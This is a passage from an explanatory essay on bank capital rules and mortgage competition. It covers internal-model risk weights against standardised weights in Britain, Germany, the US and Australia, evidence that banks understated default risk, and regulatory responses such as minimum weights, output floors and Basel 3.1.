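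Lenders in the model set the rates that earn them the most profit, given their competitors' rates, the risk of default and the capital they need. A higher rate earns more on each loan but drives some borrowers away. If Benetton knows how many borrowers a higher rate drives away, he can calculate the profit margin a lender would choose. He subtracts that margin from the actual rate and adjusts for defaults to estimate what the loan cost the lender.

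Measuring how borrowers respond to rates is difficult. A lender may charge more for a mortgage because it has attractive features that don't appear in the data. Borrowers would then seem not to mind high rates, when they were paying for those features.

Benetton solves this by using differences in rates that come from capital requirements. A higher requirement makes a mortgage more expensive for the lender to provide, but borrowers have no reason to care about it except for its effect on the rate. This works as long as a mortgage's capital requirement is unrelated to any unobserved features that attract borrowers. Because a lender's requirements vary by LTV, Benetton can compare mortgages from the same lender, which removes the effect of anything they share, such as the lender's reputation.

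Benetton concludes that a one-point increase in the capital requirement raises a lender's cost of making a mortgage by about 26 basis points, or 11%. The 2018 draft gives 28 basis points for the effect on the interest rate rather than on the lender's cost. His article for ProMarket, a blog on competition and special interests, gives a much lower figure, about 60 basis points for a ten-point increase, or 6 per point.

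The published estimate is hard to believe as a long-run cost. A one-point increase means replacing £1 of debt with £1 of capital for every £100 lent. If that costs 26p a year, capital must be 26 percentage points more expensive than debt, compared with the 8 points assumed in the earlier worked example. At that cost and a 12% capital ratio, a 30-point gap in risk weights would be worth about 94 basis points, three times the price difference that Benetton and colleagues estimated for the same gap.

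Benetton describes his estimate as an upper bound, because lenders in his model can respond to a higher capital requirement only by changing their mortgage rates. Real banks can also keep more of their profits, issue shares or pay depositors less. The estimate may be closer to the short-run cost for a bank that can't quickly raise more capital.

The difference in risk weights also means that raising every bank's required capital ratio by the same amount affects small lenders more. With weights of 35% for small lenders and 13% for large ones, a one-percentage-point increase requires another 35p of capital for each £100 lent by a small lender and 13p for each £100 lent by a large one. The 2018 draft estimates that large lenders would raise their rates by only about half as much as small ones, so a general increase in capital requirements would make the market more concentrated.

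### If every lender used the same method

Benetton simulated two ways to remove large lenders' advantage. In one, regulators abolish internal models and every lender uses standardised weights. In the other, small lenders get internal models too. The figures below come or follow from his 2020 slides:

| | Actual rules | Standardised weights for all | Internal models for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mortgage rate | 2.62% | 3.15% | 2.47% |
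| Share of the six largest lenders | 85.5% | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Herfindahl index | 16.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Demand for mortgages | – | −14% | +2% |
| Benefit to borrowers | – | −35% | +8% |

The Herfindahl index measures concentration as the sum of lenders' squared market shares. A market with about six equal lenders would have an index of 16, and one with about eight would have an index of 12 to 13. The index falls by 24% if all lenders use standardised weights and by 21% if all use internal models. Large lenders' cost advantage increased concentration by about 20% according to the 2021 article, and by 20–30% according to the draft.

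Both reforms help small lenders by similar amounts, but they have opposite effects on borrowers. Standardised weights raise large lenders' mortgage costs, which the lenders pass on to customers. The increase of 53 basis points adds about £800 to the first-year cost of a £150,000 loan. Allowing all lenders to use internal models lowers small lenders' costs and saves the average borrower about £225.

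Lower concentration does little for borrowers in these simulations. The average rate is about 0.48 percentage points above the average cost of a loan under all three sets of rules, so lenders' margins don't shrink when the largest lenders lose business. Borrowers gain when lenders need less capital and lose when they need more. Removing large lenders' advantage would therefore make mortgages cheaper only if it were done by reducing small lenders' capital requirements.

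Capital rules are also meant to make banks safer. The slides estimate that if all lenders used standardised weights, capital after expected losses would more than double at the six largest lenders. The 35% loss to borrowers is large, but it excludes the benefit to taxpayers of safer banks, so it can't be the net cost of the reform.

If all lenders used internal models, the cushion at small lenders would fall by about a third but remain larger than at the big six. In his ProMarket article, Benetton argues that this reform would therefore not threaten the financial system, and that it would make the economy less dependent on a few large banks. But his simulation gives small lenders lower weights without accounting for the cost of the models or the shortage of default data, which kept most of them from getting permission.

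Even without the advantage, the six largest lenders keep at least two thirds of the market in both simulations. Most of their market share must therefore come from other things, such as well-known brands and large branch networks. The model treats these as fixed. If cheaper capital helped large lenders build their brands and branch networks, or if fairer rules would encourage new lenders to enter, the long-run effect could be larger than 20%.

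The actual market is less concentrated than the one in the model, which groups smaller lenders' mortgages together as an outside option. According to the 2018 draft, the six largest lenders made about 70% of new mortgages in 2015–16. At the end of 2023, the six largest held 71.6% of all British mortgages, according to a Reuters calculation in Zawya's *Britain's challenger banks boosted by capital rules revamp*. The first figure covers new loans and the second all outstanding loans, so they don't show a trend, but large lenders dominated in both periods.

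### Where the riskier mortgages went

Small lenders' shift towards high-LTV mortgages left them with a riskier mix of loans. If house prices fall by 15%, a lender can still recover a 60% LTV loan by selling the house, but it may lose money on a 95% one. Benetton and colleagues worry that high-LTV loans became concentrated in lenders with less sophisticated risk management. Their evidence that these lenders were less sophisticated is indirect, since they infer it mainly from the lenders' size and lack of permission to use internal models.

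Whether this made the banking system less safe depends on which failures matter most. Benetton and colleagues expect more small lenders to fail on average, but fewer of the large ones whose failure could endanger the whole system. Reducing large lenders' advantage at low LTVs would have the opposite effect, because it would give them more reason to make high-LTV loans.

Extra capital rules for the largest banks can push even more high-LTV lending towards small lenders. Suppose supervisors raise a large bank's required capital ratio from 12% to 14%. The bank then needs another £100 of capital for a £100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 5%, or another £600 if the risk weight is 30%. The higher ratio reduces the bank's overall advantage, with the largest reduction on high-LTV loans because they have higher risk weights. The bank therefore has a stronger reason to concentrate on low-LTV loans.

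The shift changed small lenders' portfolios more than it changed who held the market's risky loans. Of the mortgages from 2009–15 that Benetton and colleagues studied, about 1.18 million were above 75% LTV, while standardised lenders made about 430,000 loans at any LTV. Even if all of those had been above 75%, IRB lenders would still have made nearly two thirds of the high-LTV loans.

Small lenders had a smaller share of mortgages in arrears than large ones. The 2018 draft reports that in June 2016, 1.7% of the six largest lenders' outstanding mortgages were in arrears, compared with 1.0% at newer "challenger" banks and 0.9% at building societies. High-LTV loans were riskier in general, with arrears of 3.1% in the 90–95% band and 0.6% in the 50–60% band. These figures are only a rough guide to how well each group chose borrowers, because they include loans made before Basel II and the lenders'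 loans differed in age and type.

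## Did large banks' lower capital reflect lower risk?

Large banks' lower capital reflected lower risk only in part, at least in Germany. After Basel II, large German banks reported lower probabilities of default when an estimate determined their capital requirement than when it didn't, even for the same company in the same year. Australia's bank supervisor replies that risk weights exaggerate large banks' overall advantage, because those banks face other charges that small banks don't. That is a good answer to complaints about the total amount of capital, but it doesn't show that large banks' estimates are accurate.

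### Safer loans or optimistic estimates

Suppose an IRB bank's models give its mortgages a risk weight of 15%, while banks using the standardised approach must use 35%. If the borrowers are safe enough to justify 15%, the bank has enough capital for its risks and the discount costs taxpayers nothing. If accurate estimates would have produced a weight of 25%, half of the 20-point discount comes from underestimating risk. The bank can still use the full discount to undercut its rivals, but depositors, their insurer or taxpayers carry the extra risk.

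Even if large banks estimate their risk accurately, the arrangement is unfair to small banks. A building society that makes equally safe mortgages still has to use a 35% risk weight, so it needs capital for a risk it doesn't have. Regulators should then lower the building society's weight. They have reason to raise the large bank's weight only if its estimates are optimistic.

Comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults helps test a bank's risk estimates, but a recession can push defaults above what even an unbiased model predicted. A better test is a second estimate for the same borrower from a bank with nothing to gain from a low estimate. Germany's gradual switch to Basel II produced such estimates.

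### Two estimates for the same company

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German business loans using the central bank's register, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. The 2021 working-paper version covers 1,603 banks, 45 of which applied to use the IRB approach. Those 45 had average assets of €133 billion, a hundred times the average for the rest, and made about half of the loans.

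The 45 banks moved to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time. Each bank gave its supervisor a plan covering up to five years, and the supervisor examined the models for each portfolio before approving the move. Some portfolios moved later because the bank had too little data or an unsatisfactory model, and others because supervisors couldn't examine all the models at once. After approval, the whole portfolio moved permanently, so a bank couldn't choose individual loans to move.

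While a portfolio was waiting, the bank still had to report PDs for its loans, but those PDs didn't affect the capital requirement, so the bank saved nothing by understating them.

A company that borrowed from two of these banks could therefore have one loan in an approved portfolio and another in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same PD, because it depends on the company rather than the loan. Loan contracts commonly treat a default on one debt as a default on all of them.

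For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29% lower in approved portfolios than in those awaiting approval. If a bank whose portfolio was awaiting approval put a company's PD at 1%, a bank with an approved portfolio would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for some banks being more optimistic than others in a particular year.

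Understating the probability of default (PD) reduces required capital by a smaller percentage than it reduces the PD, but the effect is still considerable. The median PD in the study was 0.38%. Correcting it for a 22–29% understatement raises the capital requirement on an unsecured €1 million loan from €51,900 to between €58,500 and €60,900.

### Predicted and actual defaults

The same-company comparison shows that banks disagreed, but not which of them was right. Behn and colleagues therefore also checked how many borrowers defaulted over the following year. These are the averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

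| | Approved portfolios | Waiting portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 49% | 59% |
| Initial loss, as a share of the loan | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Loans in approved portfolios defaulted more often than other loans, even though they had lower risk weights. Initial losses were almost the same in both groups, but final losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in approved portfolios.

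The recession made the understatement look worse but doesn't explain it, because the same banks slightly overestimated defaults in their waiting portfolios. In approved portfolios, the difference between actual and predicted default rates fell from 1.5 percentage points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010 as the economy recovered, but predictions were too low in all five years.

Behn and colleagues then estimated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates. They divided the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD:

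| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 using reported PDs | Capital per €100 using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The requirement for the unsecured part of these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The loans that banks rated safest account for €24.4 billion of this. Their PDs were furthest from the actual default rate, and the IRB formula is most sensitive to errors at low PDs.

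This total probably overstates the bias. Even if banks made only random mistakes, the companies whose risk they underestimated would tend to fall into the safest group, which would then default more often than predicted. Random mistakes can't explain why all four groups exceeded their predicted default rates, but they can exaggerate the first row. When the researchers instead sorted companies by the average of their banks' initial estimates, the understatement was only about 7% greater for a company a quarter of the way up the range than for one three quarters of the way up.

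The €34.7 billion also depends on default rates from a period that included a recession. The 22–29% difference is better evidence of bias, because it comes from estimates for the same companies at the same time.

### Where the understatement was greatest

If banks were trying to save capital, those that most needed to save it should have understated risk the most. Behn and colleagues found that banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company, while banks with capital ratios above 16.7% tended to overestimate defaults. PDs were also lower at banks that depended more on interest from lending and less on other income such as investment banking fees.

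The largest of the 45 banks understated PDs less than the others did. This doesn't fit the idea that the biggest banks exploit the rules most, although Behn and colleagues point out that very large banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

New loans accounted for much of the understatement. In 2009, it was about 0.8 percentage points greater for loans made in the year after Basel II took effect than for those made in the year before. In 2010, the difference was about one point. Loans still under the standardised approach showed no such change. Banks also didn't reduce the PDs of existing borrowers after approval. Supervisors might have noticed such reductions.

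Behn and colleagues think banks may have become less willing to include unfavourable information that is hard to verify. For example, a loan officer might have doubts about a company's managers but leave those doubts out of the rating. The model would then produce a low probability of default (PD) without anyone tampering with the model.

The interest rates suggest that banks knew the loans in approved portfolios were riskier than they reported. For the same company in the same year, they charged more on these loans, although they reported lower PDs for them. This evidence is less complete, because the register didn't record interest rates. The researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records.

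The lower requirements also helped large banks grow. IRB banks' business lending rose about 9% relative to standardised banks' between the two years before Basel II and the two years after. Large banks might have grown faster anyway, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans within the 45 IRB banks. Loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, which makes lower capital requirements the likely cause. It is less clear how much of this growth came from small banks' customers, though standardised banks' total lending stayed roughly flat or fell after the switch.

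### Could banks have done this without meaning to?

Suppose three banks make honest estimates of a company's PD: 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%. Under the IRB approach, the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the customer. The register then records only its PD of 0.8%. Economists call this a winner's curse, and it could make new loans riskier than predicted even if no bank meant to understate the risk.

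Behn and colleagues can't rule out that a winner's curse explains some of the understatement. However, a bank that wins customers because it thinks they are safe should charge them lower interest rates, and these banks charged higher ones.

Banks could also have sought early approval for portfolios whose models happened to be optimistic. The concentration of errors in new loans counts against this, since an optimistic model should have underestimated the risk of old loans too. The approved models were also better at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that didn't, even though their estimates of the overall level of risk were too low.

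Banks may also have chosen models that were too optimistic about safe companies and too pessimistic about risky ones. Such a model could pass a check of its average PD and still lower the bank's required capital, because the capital formula is most sensitive to changes in PD when PD is low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it can't be the whole explanation because the average PD was also too low.

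The rules might have caused the errors by preventing banks from adjusting their models. If so, giving banks more freedom should have reduced them. Under the advanced version of the IRB approach, banks estimate both the PD and the loss after a default, whereas under the simpler foundation version regulators fix the loss. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher actual losses. However, PDs were not consistently worse under the advanced version, and there was too little data to compare the two versions in the same detail as the main results.

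Supervisors may have missed the problem because they examined models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates on individual loans. They may also have been too close to the banks. Behn and colleagues say both explanations fit their results, but they have no evidence of regulatory capture or outright fraud. They think supervisors are less likely to have knowingly tolerated low estimates to encourage lending, because regulators later called the differences between banks' models a problem and tightened the rules.

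The comparison rules out the banks' simplest defence, that approved portfolios had lower PDs because they contained safer borrowers. It also makes the banks' intent less important, because a bank with too little capital is just as exposed to losses if it made an honest mistake.

### American and European evidence

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower on shared terms. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the PDs that 15 very large banks reported to American supervisors for the same syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for each loan, and another's averaged 69% above it.

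Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an average PD 7 basis points lower. Across whole portfolios, the difference in PDs between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by about 30%.

The link between low capital and optimistic risk estimates also held within individual banks over time. This is hard to explain by a lasting taste for risk, which could leave a bank with both little capital and optimistic estimates even if it wasn't trying to save capital. The link was stronger for private companies, whose risk is harder for outsiders to check.

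Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so they can't say which estimates were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period before approval, when their estimates didn't yet affect their capital requirements. Those banks could expect the same models to affect their requirements later, but this is weaker evidence of a motive than the German study provides. Loan prices also suggest that banks with less capital understated risk. At those banks, interest rates were higher relative to the reported PD, and the PD explained less of the variation in rates, though this comparison covers only eight banks.

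The two studies seem to disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos among riskier ones. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured it. For this comparison, Behn and colleagues mainly used percentages, while Plosser and Santos used percentage points. Reducing a PD from 5% to 4% is a bigger cut in percentage points than reducing one from 0.5% to 0.3% (1 point versus 0.2), but a smaller cut in percentage terms (20% versus 40%).

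*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018, published version) concluded that banks underreport risk when they are short of capital, and warned against regulation that relies on self-reporting.

Supervisors later found problems with banks' models too. The European Central Bank (ECB) began reviewing large euro-zone banks' models in 2016 and ended the review with more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct (ECB, 2021). The corrections raised risk-weighted assets by €275 billion, or 12% for the models investigated. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) mentions underestimated losses after default as one cause, and puts the average effect on banks' capital ratios at 70 basis points.

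The ECB's 12% and the German study's 76% aren't directly comparable. The ECB examined models for several kinds of risk and required banks to comply with the rules, whereas Behn and colleagues replaced predictions for one kind of lending with actual default rates. The ECB's figure is probably a better guide to how large a correction supervisors could justify across large banks as a whole.

### Why the gap in capital is smaller than the gap in risk weights

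Small Australian banks have complained that the IRB approach gives large banks an advantage in mortgages. APRA's *Is the capital benefit of being an advanced modelling bank justified?*, an article from 2023, answers that the difference is intentional and smaller than it looks. The average weights of 22% for IRB banks and 36% for standardised banks leave out several charges that fall more heavily on IRB banks:

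| | IRB bank | Standardised bank |
|---|---|---|
| Required capital ratio | 1.25 percentage points higher | No addition |
| Money that a borrower may still draw | 100% counts | 40% counts |
| Expected losses above the bank's provisions | Deducted from capital | No deduction |
| Interest-rate risk on loans and deposits | Expected to be 5–7% of total risk-weighted assets | No separate charge |

If the required ratio is 12% for a standardised bank and 13.25% for an IRB bank, a 22% risk weight at the IRB bank requires as much capital as a weight of about 24% at the standardised bank. If a customer owes A$80,000 and can draw another A$20,000, the IRB bank applies its weight to A$100,000 and the standardised bank applies its weight to A$88,000.

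After adjusting for such differences, APRA puts the gap at 6 percentage points instead of 14. For mortgages below 60% LTV, it is only 2 points. In Britain after Basel II, by contrast, the gap was widest on low-LTV loans.

APRA estimates that the remaining difference is worth 5 basis points on the average mortgage rate, or A$250 a year on a A$500,000 loan. It calculated this from the cost of capital and debt rather than from the rates banks charged. The figure is plausible, since the earlier worked example also gave a saving of about one basis point for each percentage point of risk weight.

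The charge for interest-rate risk would reduce the advantage further. This is the risk that, for example, a bank lends at fixed rates and then has to pay depositors more. APRA concedes that the higher standardised weights arguably cover some of this risk already, so including the charge in a comparison is reasonable.

APRA also says the cost of running models would reduce the difference in mortgage rates. This argument is less convincing, because a largely fixed cost has little effect on the price of the next loan.

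APRA expects the gap between IRB and standardised banks' capital requirements to be smallest in a downturn, because IRB banks' requirements rise with their estimates of default while standardised banks' requirements stay fairly stable. It says its figures come from a fairly favourable period, when the gap was wider than average. A higher requirement in a downturn can be expensive, because the bank may need more capital just as losses reduce what it has.

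APRA's rules also leave some room for error in the estimates. APRA multiplies the result of the IRB mortgage formula by 1.1, and again by between 1.4 and 2.5 depending on the type of loan, which raises the requirement by at least 54%. Reporting a PD of 0.75% when the correct figure is 1% lowers the requirement under the basic Basel formula by about 18%. An Australian IRB bank could therefore underestimate its risk somewhat and still have more capital than the basic formula would require with accurate estimates. For one type of low-risk mortgage, APRA requires three to eight times the Basel minimum.

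APRA was concerned about banks' models, so in 2008 it raised the minimum loss they had to assume on defaulted mortgages from 10% to 20%. It has since returned the minimum to 10%, and lets banks use their own estimates above that if it considers them reliable.

Supervision may also work better in Australia. APRA oversees only six IRB banks. It reviews changes to their models, visits the banks and compares their data every quarter. German supervisors received applications from 45 banks within a few years, and many banks using the IRB approach have more than 100 models. But German supervisors also approved each model and required annual checks, so approval alone is weak evidence of accuracy. APRA's papers don't compare Australian banks' PDs with later defaults.

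### Why standardised weights may be high

A standardised weight has to suit many banks without anyone checking how each chooses its borrowers. Suppose accurate estimates would give some banks' 70% LTV mortgages a weight of 15% and others' a weight of 35%. A regulator who chose the average of 25% would leave the riskier banks short of capital, and those banks would have a reason to make more such loans. A weight of 35% would avoid this, but safer banks would need more capital than their loans justify.

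APRA says it sets standardised weights conservatively because it knows less about the risks of the banks that use them. In return, small banks face fewer reporting requirements and don't have to maintain models. IRB weights can therefore be lower than standardised weights even if every IRB bank reports its risks accurately. Raising IRB weights to the standardised level would subject IRB banks to a margin meant for banks whose risks the regulator knows less about.

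APRA also wants the gap to reward investment in risk modelling, and there is some independent evidence that such modelling has benefits. Bruno, Marino and Nocera (2021) found that analysts forecast profits more accurately for large European banks that used internal models more, apparently because those banks had to disclose more about their loans. The effect faded at banks with little capital, the same kind of bank that reported low PDs in Germany and the United States.

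This defence is more convincing from the regulator's point of view than from that of a small bank with safe borrowers. Such a bank may see too few defaults to build a reliable model, so it can't prove that its loans are safe. It then has to hold extra capital because the regulator is uncertain about other banks, while its larger competitor doesn't.

### When a leverage ratio removes the benefit

A leverage ratio requires a minimum amount of capital for each pound of assets, whatever their risk, so the bank's estimates don't affect it. Under the Basel minimum of 3%, a bank needs at least £3 of capital for every £100 it lends. It must also meet its risk-weighted requirement.

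In the earlier mortgage example, the IRB bank needed £600 of capital for a £100,000 loan and the standardised bank needed £4,200. If the IRB bank makes only loans like this, a 3% leverage ratio raises its requirement to £3,000, and a lower PD would not reduce that amount. Its advantage falls from £3,600 to £1,200, and a leverage ratio of 4.2% would remove it completely.

A bank with a mix of loans may keep much more of the benefit, because the leverage ratio applies to the whole bank. Suppose it has £100,000 of mortgages with a risk weight of 5% and £100,000 of business loans with a risk weight of 75%. At a capital ratio of 12%, its risk-weighted requirement is £9,600, well above the £6,000 that a 3% leverage ratio requires. Another £100,000 of mortgages would require only £600 more capital. A leverage ratio is therefore more likely to restrict a specialist mortgage lender than a large bank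 with many kinds of business.

A 3% leverage ratio might have done little about the understatement of risk in Germany. Approved loans had an average risk weight of 49%, so with a required capital ratio of 8%, a bank already needed €3.92 of capital for every €100 of loans. The leverage ratio would have raised that requirement only for a bank with a much lower average weight.

When the leverage ratio determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank needs as much for a safe mortgage as for a risky business loan of the same size. This gives it a reason to choose the riskier loan for its higher interest rate, which was one of the problems Basel II was meant to fix.

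### How much of the discount was justified

Regulators intended part of German banks' discount. They set the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula to give slightly lower risk weights than the standardised approach, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. For loans in portfolios still waiting for IRB approval, the average standardised weight was 61.6%, and the formula would have given 59% with the probabilities of default that banks reported. In approved portfolios, however, the average weight was 49%.

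For loans to the same company, the risk weight was about 6.5 percentage points lower in approved portfolios than the IRB formula implied in portfolios still awaiting approval. Optimism could therefore account for roughly half of the 12.6-point difference between the average weights of 61.6% and 49%. This estimate is rough because the averages cover different loans, and some of the 6.5 points may come from banks' estimates of losses after default, which could have been accurate.

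The proportion may be smaller for British mortgages, because mortgage lenders see many more defaults than business lenders and depend less on private judgements about each borrower. Nobody has made a same-borrower comparison for the British loans in the pricing studies, so we don't know how much of the price advantage came from low estimates and how much from standardised weights that were too high for safe borrowers.

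Charges like APRA's can make the average gap small even if some estimates are too low, but they apply equally to careful and optimistic banks. Suppose two IRB banks have identical mortgages, and one reports risk weights of 20% and the other 15%. If both must meet a capital ratio of 13.25%, the optimistic bank needs £1,988 of capital for a £100,000 mortgage and the careful one needs £2,650. The optimistic bank has an advantage over the careful bank and the standardised bank, and it can still lower its capital requirement by reporting less risk.

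## How have regulators tried to close the gap between large and small banks?

British regulators have proposed minimum risk weights for large banks and are cutting the fixed weights that small banks use. The more important change is the cut, which takes effect in January 2027 and should close almost half of the gap on the safest mortgages. The gap grew between 2014 and 2019, because the average IRB weight fell from about 13% to just under 10% while the lowest standardised weight stayed at 35%.

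### The competition inquiry

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, was investigating current accounts and small-business lending when smaller banks complained to it about capital requirements. It had reason to look at mortgages too, although they were not one of the markets it was studying, because banks lend out much of the money in their customers' accounts as mortgages. A bank that earns less on mortgages therefore has less to spend on attracting those customers.

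In the Competition and Markets Authority's *Addendum to provisional findings* (2016), the inquiry group compared risk weights using data from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks:

| LTV | Standardised weight | Average IRB weight | Standardised as a multiple of IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 35% | 3.3% | 10.6 |
| 50–60% | 35% | 6.0% | 5.8 |
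| 60–70% | 35% | 8.9% | 3.9 |
| 70–80% | 35% | 12.7% | 2.8 |
| 80–90% | 36% | 18.4% | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 43% | 31.4% | 1.4 |

For small-business loans, the CMA found that the difference largely disappeared once it counted each bank's other capital charges. Santander, which used its own models for mortgages but not for small-business loans, disagreed. It said that if it had bought Williams & Glyn from RBS, it would have needed about 30% more capital than RBS for the same assets.

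The PRA told the CMA that, outside mortgages, extra charges on large banks had mostly offset the benefit of internal models. But it accepted that for low-LTV mortgages, the gap between large and small banks was larger than differences in risk could justify.

The PRA also tested whether the gap affected prices, using the same kind of triple-difference method that Benetton and colleagues published a year later. It estimated that IRB banks had an extra price advantage of 28 to 46 basis points on low-LTV loans. A second method, based on when each bank switched to its own models, produced an estimate of only 11 to 17 basis points.

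A third method used banks' actual risk weights. The estimated full effect on low-LTV mortgage rates was 42 basis points with data from 2009 to 2015, but only 3 when the data went back to 2005. The CMA preferred the later period because the financial crisis and the new capital rules had probably changed how lenders priced mortgages. That is reasonable, but the large difference between the estimates shows that the size of the effect was still very uncertain in 2016.

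The CMA's other evidence was weaker. Mortgages made up at least 60% of retail assets at eight IRB banks, compared with 10–40% at four of the six standardised banks that made mortgages. This difference is consistent with capital rules keeping standardised banks out of the market, but some of those banks may have preferred other business, and the CMA acknowledged that it had data on only a few.

### Why the inquiry stopped

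All members of the inquiry group provisionally agreed that standardised banks were at a disadvantage in low-LTV mortgages. Two members, Alasdair Smith and Tom Hoehn, thought the evidence also showed a barrier to entry or expansion in retail banking generally. The majority wanted to know more about the scale of the effect before deciding.

The CMA was understandably cautious about concluding that mortgage risk weights kept new banks out of current accounts. To show this, it would have needed to know how much profit banks using standardised risk weights were losing on mortgages and how much of it they could earn back elsewhere, and it hadn't tried to measure the loss.

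The CMA then decided not to investigate further, mainly because Britain's capital rules came from European Union law, which it had no power to change. International regulators were also already revising the rules, and the PRA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said they were treating the problem as a priority. The CMA therefore never decided whether the gap was a barrier to entry.

Metro Bank, a new lender, told the inquiry that it needed six to ten times as much capital as large lenders for a mortgage to the same customer on the same property. The table supports this for loans below 60% of the property's value, but for loans above 70% the multiple is less than three.

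In August 2016, after the CMA published its final findings, Metro Bank (2016) said it was "astonished" that they didn't include a recommendation for the PRA to look into disproportionate capital requirements. The complaint was fair, since the CMA could have made that recommendation without any power over European law. But it may not have changed much, because the PRA was already working on the problem.

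To narrow the gap, the PRA believed that large banks' models had to allow for more uncertainty and that the standardised weights had to reflect British risks better.

### Minimum risk weights for large banks' mortgages

Large banks' risk weights kept falling after the inquiry. The Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation paper *Internal Ratings Based UK mortgage risk weights* (2020) reported that average weights at individual IRB lenders ranged from about 4% to 17%. Different models gave very different weights even to loans with similar loan-to-value ratios.

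A growing economy and rising house prices explained part of the fall. The PRA was concerned that the models were based on past defaults, when British lenders had little experience of a slump severe enough to cause heavy losses on low-LTV loans. A model that fits 20 years of mild losses well can still be wrong about losses in such a slump.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed that lenders using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach apply a risk weight of at least 7% to every British mortgage and average at least 10% across all of them. It chose these figures partly by comparison with the standardised approach, whose lowest mortgage risk weight was due to fall to 20%. The PRA doubted that a model could justify much less than a third of that weight on any one loan, or less than half of it on average.

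A minimum average risk weight could encourage risky lending if used alone. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages with an average modelled weight of 8%. A 10% minimum raises its risk-weighted assets from £8 billion to £10 billion. If the bank then replaces £10 billion of these mortgages with riskier ones weighted at 28%, its modelled risk-weighted assets rise to the same £10 billion, so it needs no extra capital for the extra risk.

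A minimum weight for each loan leaves less room for this because it directly raises the weights of the safest loans. But it gives the same 7% weight to every loan that the models would weight below 7%, so a bank saves no capital by choosing the safest of them.

The cost would be small for most lenders. At a capital ratio of 13%, raising the risk weight on a £100,000 mortgage from 3.3% to 7% requires another £481 of capital. If capital costs 8 percentage points more than debt, as in the earlier example, the lender would pay about £38 more a year, or 4 basis points of the loan. A bank whose leverage ratio already determines its capital requirement would pay nothing extra.

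The PRA expected average weights to rise slightly, with larger increases at a few lenders. Its main aim was to stop the weights from falling further, and it presented helping competition as an additional benefit.

Norway, Finland, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands had also acted against low modelled weights by then. Australia had gone much further than Britain proposed to. In 2016, APRA raised the average weight on IRB banks' mortgages from about 16% to at least 25%. It later replaced that temporary measure with the multipliers described earlier, but much of the increase has lasted, with an average of 22% in APRA's more recent figures.

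### The output floor

An output floor limits the total benefit a bank can get from its internal models. Under the Basel version, the bank must use the higher of its modelled risk-weighted assets and 72.5% of the total calculated under the standardised approach.

Suppose two banks each have £100 billion of mortgages, with an average risk weight of 10% under their own models and 25% under the standardised approach. The second bank also has £50 billion of business loans, with a risk weight of 100% under both.

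| | Mortgages only | Mortgages and business loans |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled risk-weighted assets | £10 billion | £60 billion |
| Standardised risk-weighted assets | £25 billion | £75 billion |
| Floor at 72.5% | £18.1 billion | £54.4 billion |
| Amount the bank must use | £18.1 billion | £60 billion |

At a capital ratio of 13%, the first bank's requirement rises from £1.3 billion to about £2.4 billion. The second bank's requirement doesn't change, because its business loans keep its total above the floor. It can still use a 10% weight on mortgages and undercut both the specialist lender and the standardised banks.

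The PRA gave this as a reason for separate mortgage minimums. Its example and the arithmetic both suggest that an output floor is a poor way to help small mortgage lenders compete with large, diversified banks. It could even help those banks compete against a building society that has paid for its own models. The mortgage minimums would have a milder version of the same problem, since building societies can't easily move into other lending. But most building societies use the standardised approach and would gain from any increase in their competitors' risk weights.

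New Zealand chose a stricter output floor of 85% in 2022. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in effect set the floor at 100% by preventing the largest banks from using models to reduce their requirements below the standardised level.

A higher floor makes banks safer if their models are too optimistic, but it also gives them less reason to use models. The British Bankers' Association, then the industry's trade body, warned that some IRB banks might return to the standardised approach. Borrowers could also pay more, as in Benetton's simulation of standardised weights for every lender, though a 72.5% floor is much less severe.

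### Lower weights for standardised banks

Regulators can instead reduce the capital that small banks need. The latest Basel reforms, known in Britain as Basel 3.1, cut the standardised risk weight on low-LTV mortgages from 35% to 20%. For a £100,000 mortgage below 50% LTV, the table below compares this change with the PRA's proposed 7% minimum. It uses the CMA's IRB weight of 3.3% and a capital ratio of 13% for both banks.

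| | Standardised bank's capital | IRB bank's capital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the CMA's data | £4,550 | £429 | £4,121 |
| With only the 7% minimum | £4,550 | £910 | £3,640 |
| With only the 20% standardised weight | £2,600 | £429 | £2,171 |
| With both | £2,600 | £910 | £1,690 |

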